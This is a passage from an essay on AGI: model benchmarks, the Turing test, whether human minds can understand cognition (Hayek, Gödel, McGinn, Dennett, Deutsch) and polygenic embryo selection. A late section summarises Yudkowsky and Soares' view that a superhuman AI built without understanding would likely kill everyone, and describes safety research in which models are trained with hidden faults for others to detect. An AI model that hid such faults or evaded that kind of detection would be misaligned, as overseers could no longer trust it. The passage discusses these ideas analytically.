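With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, rising to 75% with a penalty of three points. The large differences between current models fit the view that developers can reduce guessing. But a model that guesses this often can't yet replace a careful professional without supervision.

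Another weakness is the amount of data used in training. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, on some 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, about a hundred-thousandth as many.

The comparison flatters the child a little. Llama also had to learn law, medicine and several languages, and children see and touch things as well as hearing about them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that vision makes up the difference. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the two optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, that comes to

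16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about twice as many bytes as there are in Llama's training text. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well, so vision can't be the main reason why people need so few words. A better explanation is that evolution gave children a more suitable inductive bias. If so, a theory of how children learn would be useful to engineers, though they have made some progress without one. The BabyLM contest limits training text to 100 million words, and its best model of 2023 did better on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words.

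A functional equivalent of human intelligence doesn't have to learn as people do, so needing huge amounts of data is no objection if the machine ends up with the abilities. It is an objection when the task is to learn something new from very little data. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet designed a test of this ability, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply it to a new one. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 5% of the original puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5%, using an enormous amount of computing. A harder version came out in March 2025, and leading models' scores on it rose from a few per cent to over 50% by the end of the year. A third version consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the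 goal and the rules, and using fewer moves earns a higher score. Each new version has exposed a real gap between people and the machines of the time, but the first two were poor predictors of how long the gap would last.

Physical skill is harder to improve in this way. Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Part of the reason today is that there is no record of hand movements comparable to the text used to train language models. Reading Llama's training text at 250 words a minute without stopping would take over 80,000 years, while a hundred robots running day and night for a year would gather only a hundred years of experience. Simulation helps a lot with walking, but less with handling cloth or food, because the simulator has to model friction and softness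 accurately. Poor physical skill wouldn't disqualify a machine from AGI as defined here, which concerns intellectual tasks, but it would under any definition that includes physical work such as plumbing.

### Which tests for AGI have machines passed?

Machines have passed the Turing test, the oldest test of machine intelligence. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran such a game with GPT-4.5. When the model was told to adopt a particular personality, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time. Five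 minutes of small talk tests very little of what people can do, and few researchers concluded that GPT-4.5 was an AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* sets the standard at a well-educated adult and uses a checklist based on human ability tests. The checklist has ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, just under 60%. The checklist is good at showing where a model is weak. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total is less informative, because a machine with full marks in nine areas and no ability to remember the previous day would score 90% despite a serious handicap at work.

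Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", which a system meets if it can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. He doesn't think any system has met it yet. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he thought it more likely than not that one would by the end of 2027.

Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has a much harder test. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see if it can come up with general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. No machine has passed this test. Passing would be excellent evidence of originality, since the answer couldn't have leaked into the training data, and so a reason to call the machine generally intelligent. But far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail only because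 it had too little to learn from. Almost every human would fail too, so failing is no reason to deny that a machine is generally intelligent.

The invariant subspace result is impressive in the way Hassabis wants, but it answers a question mathematicians had already stated precisely, whereas Einstein had to see that gravity needed a new kind of theory. Current systems thus outperform most people on some parts of these tests and do worse than a competent office worker on others, and whether they count as "nearly AGI" depends on whether one judges them by the best parts or the worst.

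Forecast timelines have nevertheless become much shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Hassabis expects AGI within two or three years. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. After the Riemann hypothesis, it would be unwise to trust any of these dates much, including the late ones.

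### Do people still do the important part?

Roitblat objected that people frame the problems and supply the data, while the machine only adjusts its parameters. Some of this is still true. Riemann posed the hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude's training included the work of thousands of number theorists. The proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

But a human mathematician who had proved it would have depended on most of the same help. Mathematicians usually work on questions that other people have posed, with tools that other people invented, and nobody thinks this makes them unintelligent. The amount of guidance also varies a lot. In an article that Torres summarises, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of work with Claude with 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Someone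 still had to write the prompt, but if that was the only framing a person provided in these cases, it is hard to argue that the person did most of the thinking.

The objection about data is stronger. Just as Bakewell started with existing sheep, the developers of language models start with text that people have already written. The text contains arguments, corrections, plans and jokes, so a system that learns to predict it has many examples of human thinking to imitate. Machine learning has shown that engineers can reproduce many abilities of human intelligence by using what it has produced, but not that they could do so without that material. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it was playing a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

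The argument from the missing theory, however, depends on whether people contributed a theory of cognition, not on how much they contributed. They supplied text, problems, computing power, an objective and much trial and error. None of them knew how people think, and the text doesn't explain it either. A defender of the argument can still predict that closing the remaining gaps in memory, learning from little data and choosing problems will require such a theory, and engineers are now testing that prediction.

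## Can human minds understand themselves?

If closing those gaps requires a theory of cognition, people may be unable to find one, according to the argument from limited minds. Whether they succeed depends on who is trying and how much they want to know. One person might try to understand every detail of their own brain, or only the principles by which brains think. A community might attempt either, with the help of notebooks and computers.

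No one could know their own brain in full detail. Someone who learned one connection a second, without sleeping, would need about three million years to learn all 100 trillion, and the learning would keep changing the connections. But biologists understand how hearts pump without knowing where every cell of their own heart is. A theory of cognition would also describe principles, so anyone who argues that human minds can't understand themselves has to show that the principles are out of reach too, for communities as well as individuals.

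### Hayek's limit

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought he could prove that no brain can fully explain itself. *The Sensory Order* (1952) treats perception and thought as kinds of classification, in which the brain sorts events by responding to them differently. In his view, explaining something means building a model of it in the brain, which is a more elaborate form of sorting.

Suppose that an object either has or lacks each of *n* properties. Hayek measures the object's complexity by *n*. A sorter that responds differently to every combination of properties has to distinguish

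2ⁿ kinds of object

which for 20 properties is about a million. Hayek measures the sorter's complexity by this larger number, and concludes that an explainer must always be more complex than what it explains. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it couldn't fully explain itself either.

One of Hayek's illustrations is a calculator that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500 million pairs of numbers that add up to the highest of these, nearly as many that add up to the next highest, and so on. The calculator therefore can't display how many different sums it can do, but this is a limit of the display. The total for sums of two numbers is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which can be calculated with a short formula and written on one line.

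The general proof has a similar weakness, because Hayek compares a count of properties with a count of combinations of properties. A sorter with only 20 on-off detectors can tell about a million kinds of object apart. It would need a vastly bigger memory to store a separate model of every possible sorter like itself, but neuroscientists only have to model the kind of brain that people have.

Hayek accepts that even if the proof worked, people could still understand the principles by which the brain works. Most people who know how clocks work couldn't predict exactly where the hands of a particular clock will be, and a physicist who understands waves can't predict the shape of the next one at a given spot in the ocean. Hayek offers his own theory as an explanation of this kind. He also allows that people who knew the principle might build "a machine fully reproducing the action of the brain",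 and that this machine could predict what a brain would do when the machine's designers couldn't. He compares it to a calculating machine, which gives answers its designers didn't know in advance. So Hayek's limit wouldn't prevent people from building a human-level machine, although he assumes they would know the principle first.

Hayek's limit also applies to one brain at a time. If something more complex than a brain can explain a brain, a thousand scientists with computers may be complex enough to do it. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends his theory to scientific knowledge, which it treats as more than the sum of what individual scientists contribute. A full list of a brain's connections would fit on some twenty large hard drives. It would be too long for anyone to read in full, but people could still look things up in it, as researchers already do with the wiring of the fly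 brain.

### A program that contains its own text

Hayek had another reason for thinking that a mind can't explain itself completely. A full model of the world would have to include the brain that holds the model, and therefore a model of the model, and so on forever. He called the idea of the mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction".

This two-line program, in the language Python, contains a complete description of itself without any such regress:

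```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Anyone who runs it will see exactly those two lines appear on the screen. The first line stores a piece of text under the name s. The text is a template for the whole program, with a gap, marked %r, where the text itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the text and prints the result. (The \n starts a new line, and %% comes out as a single %.)

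The program uses the same text twice, first as the template and then as what fills the gap, so the template doesn't have to contain a smaller copy of itself. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read as instructions for making proteins and also copy when they divide. John von Neumann worked out this double use for self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that programmers can give any program in a general-purpose language access to its own full text. The program can then do whatever computers can do with text, such as counting its letters or looking for mistakes in it.

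So a system can, without contradiction, contain a complete description of itself, but that doesn't mean it understands itself. Almost every cell in your body carries a copy of your genome, yet people knew nothing about genomes for most of history. The two-line program has its description only because a programmer supplied it, whereas scientists have to discover theirs.

The description also covers only the program's text, not everything that happens in the computer as it runs. A memory of a billion bits generally needs all billion to record its own state at a given moment, which leaves no room to do anything with the record. Even a program that has its own text can't always work out what it will do, because Turing showed that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. These results limit how much detail a system can know about itself and how well it can predict its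 own behaviour, but they don't limit its understanding of the principles by which it works.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel used a similar kind of self-reference to prove that mathematics can't be reduced to a fixed set of rules. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a mechanical procedure can check whether a proof is correct. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its opposite. Gaifman (2000) explains in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show* that any consistent formal system that can express some elementary arithmetic has sentences it can neither prove nor refute.

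Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. The statement "*x* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *y*" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, B(x, y), and Gödel constructed a sentence H that amounts to

for every number x, not B(x, code of H)

H means that H has no proof in the system. If the system did prove H, that proof would have a code number, and the system could use that number to prove that H is false. A consistent system therefore can't prove H, so H is true.

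A second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This reasoning can be written as a proof within the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then H". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove H, which we have just ruled out.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds can't be machines. A machine that proves theorems follows the rules of some formal system, so if it is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence it can't prove. But a person, he argued, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. Koellner (2018) traces the argument's appeal to this impression that people, looking at a system from outside, can see truths that the system can't prove. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The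 Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that brains must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. If Penrose is right, no ordinary computer will ever be an AGI, and a theory of cognition will have to wait for new physics.

The standard objection is that H is true only if the machine is consistent. A person can prove only that *if* the machine is consistent, then H is true, and the machine can prove that too. To do better, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and even experts misjudge the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

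People may also be inconsistent. Lucas replies that, mistakes aside, we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But a defender of machines can make the same allowance for a machine's mistakes by setting aside whatever it later retracts.

Lucas also describes the argument as a contest. His opponent proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas finds the sentence that it can't prove. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf points out that the opponent is human and may be able to design only fairly simple machines. Beating all of those wouldn't show that Lucas could beat every possible machine. Lucas would also have to see each machine's program, because he couldn't work out H without it. In *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas answers that he never offered a direct proof, only a "schema of disproof" to use on whatever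 machine an opponent puts forward. This is a considerable retreat, because it leaves out machines that nobody can put forward.

### "Perhaps I cannot ascertain which one"

Benacerraf then asks what Gödel's theorems do imply about minds. Take a mathematician called Ruth and a machine M, and suppose that all of the following are true:

1. M can prove everything that Ruth can prove.
2. Ruth can prove that M's rules include basic arithmetic.
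3. Ruth can prove that she can prove everything M can.

"Prove" has a strong sense here, in which nobody can prove anything false. Ruth therefore knows that whatever she can prove is consistent. She can show that she can prove all of M's theorems, so she can prove that M is consistent. M can prove everything that Ruth can, so M can prove this too. But a machine that can prove the basic facts of arithmetic and its own consistency must be inconsistent. Ruth can prove everything M can, so she is inconsistent as well, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can prove anything false.

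At least one of the three assumptions must be false. Lucas would reject the claim that M can prove everything Ruth can. Benacerraf points out that Ruth might be a machine with a program so complicated that she can't show what it can prove. "If I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one," he writes. Even with a printout of her own program, she couldn't prove both that it includes basic arithmetic and that she can prove everything it can.

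One person who heard this result took it to mean that psychology as we know it is impossible. Benacerraf didn't take sides, but the conclusion seems much too strong, because psychologists hardly ever prove anything in this sense. If a laboratory copied Ruth's brain and the copy answered 10,000 mathematical questions just as she does, that would be excellent evidence that the copy has her abilities. Gödel's theorems don't rule out such evidence, and the engineers could build the copy without proving anything about it.

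### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky has a more general reason to expect limits. He distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which will always elude us. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls the existence of such mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts that people are part of the organic world. The same genes that let us grow arms and legs prevent us from growing wings. Rats can't learn to run a maze that requires a turn at each prime-numbered junction, however long they train, because they lack the concept of a prime number. Chomsky would be surprised if human minds had no such limits.

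He is probably right that there are some, but we can't tell from the comparison where they are. A theory of cognition might be beyond us or well within our abilities.

A mystery might not stop engineers either. Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space, and he never found a mechanism to explain it. Later physicists stopped asking for the world itself to be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. Engineers can use those theories to steer spacecraft even if gravity is a mystery in Chomsky's sense. A theory of cognition could be equally useful even if nobody ever felt they understood why brains can think. Chomsky advises scientists of the mind to follow the example of John Dalton and other early chemists, who built a successful body of theory long before anyone could connect it to physics.

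In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that people cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He calls this kind of limit cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the property of being an electron.

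McGinn considers two ways of finding the missing property. We could look inward, but introspection shows us our experiences, not how they depend on the brain. Or we could study the brain, but our senses show us only things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no arrangement in space could make it clear why there is any experience at all. Scientists often infer things they can't see, such as molecules, but only to explain what they do see. The visible workings of the brain have physical explanations, so McGinn thinks scientists will never need to introduce the missing property.

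If McGinn is right, greater intelligence won't help. He says that our descendants will still fail to solve the problem, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form concepts by perceiving and introspecting. Anyone who hopes that genetically enhanced people will solve it therefore needs a different account of our limits.

McGinn's argument is also about consciousness, not intelligence. In *Is the Problem of Consciousness Hard?* (2025), he writes that we can understand the basic property of language, its power to combine words into endless new sentences. He even thinks consciousness is "not that hard to construct", since evolution produced it early and in simple animals. But he still holds his main claim. In *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026, Kuhn quotes him as calling the mystery a "blind-spot" in human minds and consciousness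 itself no more amazing than fur or teeth.

Closure might still apply to thought as well as consciousness. In his London Review of Books review of McGinn's book, the philosopher Jerry Fodor notes that McGinn thinks the difficulty also affects intentionality, the way thoughts are about things. That would leave a gap in any theory of cognition. It would matter less to engineers, who can get a machine to answer questions about Paris without settling what makes its internal states about Paris.

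### Dennett's pencil and paper

The philosopher Daniel Dennett found McGinn's pessimism embarrassing. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), he accepts that some things may always be beyond human understanding, but objects that McGinn considers only the unaided brain. Dennett thinks people probably couldn't grasp long division without pencil and paper, let alone calculus. Language and computers also extend our abilities, so nobody can tell what we can understand by considering only what we can do in our heads.

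Dennett is also unconvinced by the comparison with a monkey, which can't understand questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he says. People, by contrast, understand the questions about consciousness quite well. Dennett asks for one real example of a creature that can definitely understand a question but could never understand the answer.

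McGinn describes an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It would notice that water freezes and wonder why, but could never think of molecules. He adds that real children can often appreciate a problem before they can understand the solution, but this limit is temporary, and Dennett wants a permanent case. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* defends the comparison with animals by separating closure that involves language from closure that doesn't. This keeps closure possible, which Dennett never denied, but he objects to treating it as established.

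Another of Dennett's replies is weaker. Chomsky and Fodor hold that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so Dennett asks why we couldn't understand the sentences that state the solution. But most of us can read a sentence from a quantum physics textbook and recognise that it is grammatical without knowing what it means.

His best point for a theory of intelligence is that cognitive scientists already have some of the concepts McGinn asks for, midway between experience and nerve cells. These scientists describe what a brain does as a programmer describes software, without mentioning the hardware. This is Marr's algorithmic level, and the account of reward learning in dopamine cells shows that people can find explanations at this level. Nobody has yet explained reasoning this way, but it would be odd if human minds could understand one of the brain's algorithms and none of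 the others.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch rejects closure altogether. He holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other being could. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he divides the argument into hardware and software. He says a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program given enough time and memory, and people can add to both with better technology. If aliens had special hardware for concepts that our brains aren't built for, he argues, that hardware would just be another computer, so we could build a device that did the same job and connect it to ourselves.

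As for software, Deutsch told Naval that the human way of creating knowledge is the most powerful there can be, and that assuming a better one is "equivalent to invoking the supernatural". He thinks people are able to solve every problem, though he doesn't promise that they will. If they fail, he thinks it will be because of their own mistakes.

The argument about hardware is sound, but being able to run a program is not the same as understanding what it does. With enough paper and patience, a clerk could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and still be a poor chess player. Deutsch also believes that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, yet he thinks apes can't explain anything. So hardware can't be what makes people universal, and his argument depends on the claim that human software can reach every possible explanation. Deutsch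 gives no proof of this, and it isn't supernatural to suppose that some other program might reach explanations that ours never will.

Patel asked whether adults who score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey could come up with the theory of quantum computing. More than a fifth of American adults score at this level, and they struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that, except in cases of brain damage, they could learn to understand the theory. He thinks their culture or what they want to learn holds them back, not the capacity of their brains. This may be true of many of them. But if a person's failure to understand something always counts as a lack of interest or preparation, no failure could count against his view.

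### What evidence could decide?

Deutsch concedes that his view is a philosophical theory that "could not be proved wrong by experiment". He defends it by arguing that anyone who calls a problem insoluble must explain why. Mathematicians have done this by proving that no method can settle certain questions, but a general warning against human arrogance is not such an explanation. The demand is fair, and Hayek and McGinn both try to meet it. But even if their explanations are correct, Hayek's concerns the brain's full detail and McGinn's concerns consciousness, not the principles of intelligence.

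Chomsky (2020) thinks we should look for our limits by experiment while we push against them. Advanced AI may make this possible by producing results that people then try to understand. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an early case, but it is not yet a good test because the obstacle is a shortage of time, and Deutsch already accepts that time and memory limit us. Reading the proof's 17 million lines at one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

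A better test would use a short explanation. Suppose one AI system could teach another to solve a new kind of problem with ten pages of text, but no person could learn to do it from those pages, even with years of lessons and all the notes and software they wanted. This would be strong evidence of closure, and close to the example Dennett asked for. If people could always eventually learn from such explanations, Deutsch's view would become more credible. It still wouldn't be certain, because McGinn suggests in *Interrogative Closure* that there may be questions we can't even ask, and nobody could include those in a test.

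Some predictions that science would never answer a question have failed, which also favours optimism. John Locke thought a true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn admits that this now looks wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, and within thirty years astronomers were finding out from the colours in their light. But such a list will always look encouraging, because solving a problem shows that a pessimist was wrong, and no comparable event would show that one was right.

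The same imbalance applies to a theory of cognition. People would show that they can understand one by finding it, or by following one that a machine had found. Continued failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the theory is beyond us, and that even if it is within reach, there was an 80% chance that psychologists would still not have found it after about 150 years of experiments. Their failure should then raise your estimate only to

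0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%

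## Do AGI or its safety require smarter humans, and could genetics supply them?

Stephen Hsu suggested in his 2015 essay that smarter people might find a theory of cognition if we can't. He also works on the genetics of intelligence, and at the time he was advising the Chinese sequencing company BGI, where he had founded a laboratory for the subject. He later co-founded Genomic Prediction, which tests embryos. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote his guess that "people are going to be interested" in a test that triples a child's chance of getting into MIT.

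### Hsu's search through possible programs

In the Nautilus essay, Hsu describes AI as a search through an effectively infinite landscape of possible programs. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs just 1,000 bits long, and almost none of them do anything intelligent. Evolution searched the landscape by brute force, which is impractical for engineers, so they need some idea of where to look. Hsu thinks we underestimate the difficulty because we see intelligent people every day. He compares us to islanders who find the wreckage of a wartime aircraft and suppose they could make aluminium propellers.

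He also thinks that a few exceptional people make the important discoveries. His examples are Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who both contributed to the idea of a computer that stores its program in memory. By 2015, in his view, AI was difficult even for very able people. He quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who said that understanding neural networks in full generality "tests the limits of the human mind". He also quotes Chomsky, who said in 1983 that some of the brightest students at MIT were choosing biology over physics, partly because biology still had discoveries that an intelligent human being could make.

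Hsu expected that by 2050 scientists would have begun editing embryos to produce people cleverer than anyone in history. He thought these people would invent better machine learning, which would help scientists read genomes and so produce even better minds. He allowed that machines might eventually overtake them.

Eleven years later, trained networks are still largely mysterious, as Hsu expected, but developers have steadily improved them anyway. Training avoids much of the search problem because it improves one program in small steps, without examining most of the possible programs. Hsu may still be right that AI research depends heavily on a few brilliant people, but so far it hasn't needed people made smarter through genetics.

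Hsu also predicted a sudden improvement in genetics. People's genomes differ in millions of places, and thousands of these affect intelligence, each very slightly. With too little data, a learning algorithm picks many wrong places. Hsu calculated that the algorithm would start to pick mostly the right ones above a threshold of about a million genomes, and he expected researchers to have that many within about a decade.

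Something like this happened early for height. In 2018 Hsu and colleagues used data from fewer than half a million people to build a score that correlated at about 0.65 with actual height. Scores for mental traits have improved more gradually. Scores from a 2018 study of 1.1 million people explained 11–13% of the variation in how long people stay in education, and those from a 2022 study of three million explained 12–16%. Genetic prediction of intelligence itself hasn't been fairly tested, because nobody has given a good IQ test to a million people and also read their DNA. Much of the data comes from UK Biobank, a large British health study whose reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes.

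### Smarter people to make AI safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want smarter humans for a different reason. They believe that companies can "grow" a superhuman machine by training it, without understanding it, and that such a machine would probably kill everyone. They think understanding is required for alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

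1. Engineers can grow a superhuman machine without understanding how it works.
2. They can't align it without understanding it far better than anyone does now.
3. Today's researchers are nowhere near that, and can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely looks good.
4. Therefore someone smarter should do the work, and nobody should build the machine until then.

Under this argument, a theory of cognition is needed to make AGI safe but not to build it, so the argument is compatible with everything machine learning has achieved without such a theory.

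In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly thought they were close to turning lead into gold. People can usually recover from mistakes like that, but Yudkowsky and Soares think we couldn't recover from one in alignment. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They call the plan to make humans smarter very uncertain and want people to pursue other plans as well.

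Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years on the problem at MIRI, concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve it, and doubts that anyone alive is. He now promotes "reprogenetics", the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children.

Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) should do more for safety than for danger. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but cutting in a way that helps takes a great deal of knowledge. People who want to build a powerful machine can also fail many times and learn from each failure, while people who want a safe one may get only one attempt and so will have to work out the answer in advance.

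### Is brainpower the bottleneck?

Alchemy is an awkward example for Yudkowsky and Soares because Isaac Newton, one of the smartest people who ever lived, wrote about a million words on it and made no progress. Chemists later made progress with better methods, such as weighing what went into a reaction and what came out. If alignment researchers mainly lack a way to find out whether they are wrong, smarter researchers might make more sophisticated mistakes.

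Yudkowsky himself has written that paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each wouldn't produce great alignment work, because many of them excel in fields where results are easy to check, and neither they nor the people paying them could tell good alignment research from bad. This suggests that alignment needs judgement at least as much as raw ability. Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks too, and that more intelligence should help with them. It probably helps somewhat, but Newton's alchemy shows that an extremely intelligent person can still have too little judgement.

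Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen takes this objection seriously, but replies that smarter researchers would more easily see the danger, and that others would find it harder to carry on if people obviously smarter than them kept telling them to stop. But people worried about the dangers of AI founded several of the companies that now lead the field, so recognising a danger doesn't reliably make people stop.

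AI systems might do the research instead of smarter humans. They can already choose experiments in AI research more efficiently than human experts, at least when the results are numerical. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would already be dangerous. They add that nobody has correct answers to train such an AI on, or any way to check whether its proposals are safe.

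Their stronger point is that safety research is hard to check. A computer could verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had stated exactly what it had to prove, and nobody can yet state as precisely what makes a mind safe. But some safety research is easier to check. For instance, one team can train a model to have a hidden fault, and another can test whether a new method finds it. AI systems can help with this kind of work even if they can't solve the whole problem.

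If enhanced humans produced a plan for safe AI that nobody else could follow, the rest of us would have to take that on trust too. Yudkowsky and Soares think we could trust them, because people come "pre-aligned", with much the same brains and emotions. That is a good reason to trust an unusually clever person more than an alien machine. But tyrants have human brains and emotions too, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people are right to worry about a power grab. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance intelligence only slowly, and put the work in a well-designed institution.

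### Choosing the best of ten embryos

The most practical genetic method today is to choose between embryos. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, and a laboratory can read an embryo's DNA from a few of its cells. It then calculates a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect:

score = sum of (copies of each variant × that variant's estimated effect)

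Each embryo has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant. If parents pick the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the child's IQ will on average exceed that of an embryo picked at random by about

gain ≈ i(n) × r × 15/√2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. The genetic scores of embryos from the same parents have about half the variance of those of unrelated people, so their standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. The r is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ, which would be 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. The i(n) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred increases the gain by only about 60%.

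Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested this reasoning with real DNA. They took the genomes of young Greek men who had done cognitive tests, paired them at random on a computer, and shuffled each pair's DNA as reproduction would to make ten imaginary embryos. Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, which means that r was about 0.21. The formula gives

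1.54 × 0.21 × 15/√2 ≈ 3.4 points

and the simulations gave about 3. With five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5.

These are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues also considered a better score, which they expected to raise the average by 6 points. Even on generous assumptions, the child's IQ could fall anywhere from 88 to 125, and about one selected child in four would still be below the population average. They tested the method on height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five.

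Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, had been more optimistic. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. The formula gives that figure only if r is about 0.71, which means the score explains half of all the variation in IQ. Even so, they expected the effects over the next 50 years to be significant but "likely not drastic".

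### What companies sell in 2026

Several American companies now sell predictions of an embryo's intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (November 2026) reports that Nucleus, a start-up backed by the investor Peter Thiel's fund, projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, describes this as how far apart a couple's embryos are, which sounds like the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

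If so, the number is plausible but easy to misread. The highest and lowest of ten random draws are on average 2 × 1.54 = 3.08 standard deviations apart, and a gap of 14.3 points requires an r of about 0.44. But couples who skip the test choose an embryo more or less at random with respect to IQ, so the test gains them only half the gap, about 7 points. If 14.3 points were the gain over a random choice, r would have to be 0.88, far higher than for any existing score.

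A competitor, Herasight, has given more evidence. It tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank. Comparing siblings matters because a score can predict differences between families for reasons that don't help anyone choose an embryo. For example, parents pass on their neighbourhood and habits as well as their genes. Between siblings, the equivalent of r was 0.36. Herasight then corrected for the short test, which measures intelligence imprecisely:

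0.36 / √0.61 ≈ 0.46

Here 0.61 is the test's reliability, the correlation between people's results when they take it twice. The correction is standard, and it makes sense because parents care about a child's ability rather than their score on 13 questions. But Herasight won't publish exactly how it built its genetic score, so outsiders can't fully check it.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written before these results, he assumed that a score based on common variants could explain at most 14% of the variation between siblings, which limits r to about 0.37. For comparison, he notes that a person's IQ score differs by 8 points on average between two tests taken within a month. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an earlier analysis, puts the limit for choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 points,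 but its estimate is based on data from unrelated people and may include some effects of family background.

| | r | Average gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues' score | 0.21 | 3.4 points |
| Herasight, uncorrected | 0.36 | 5.9 points |
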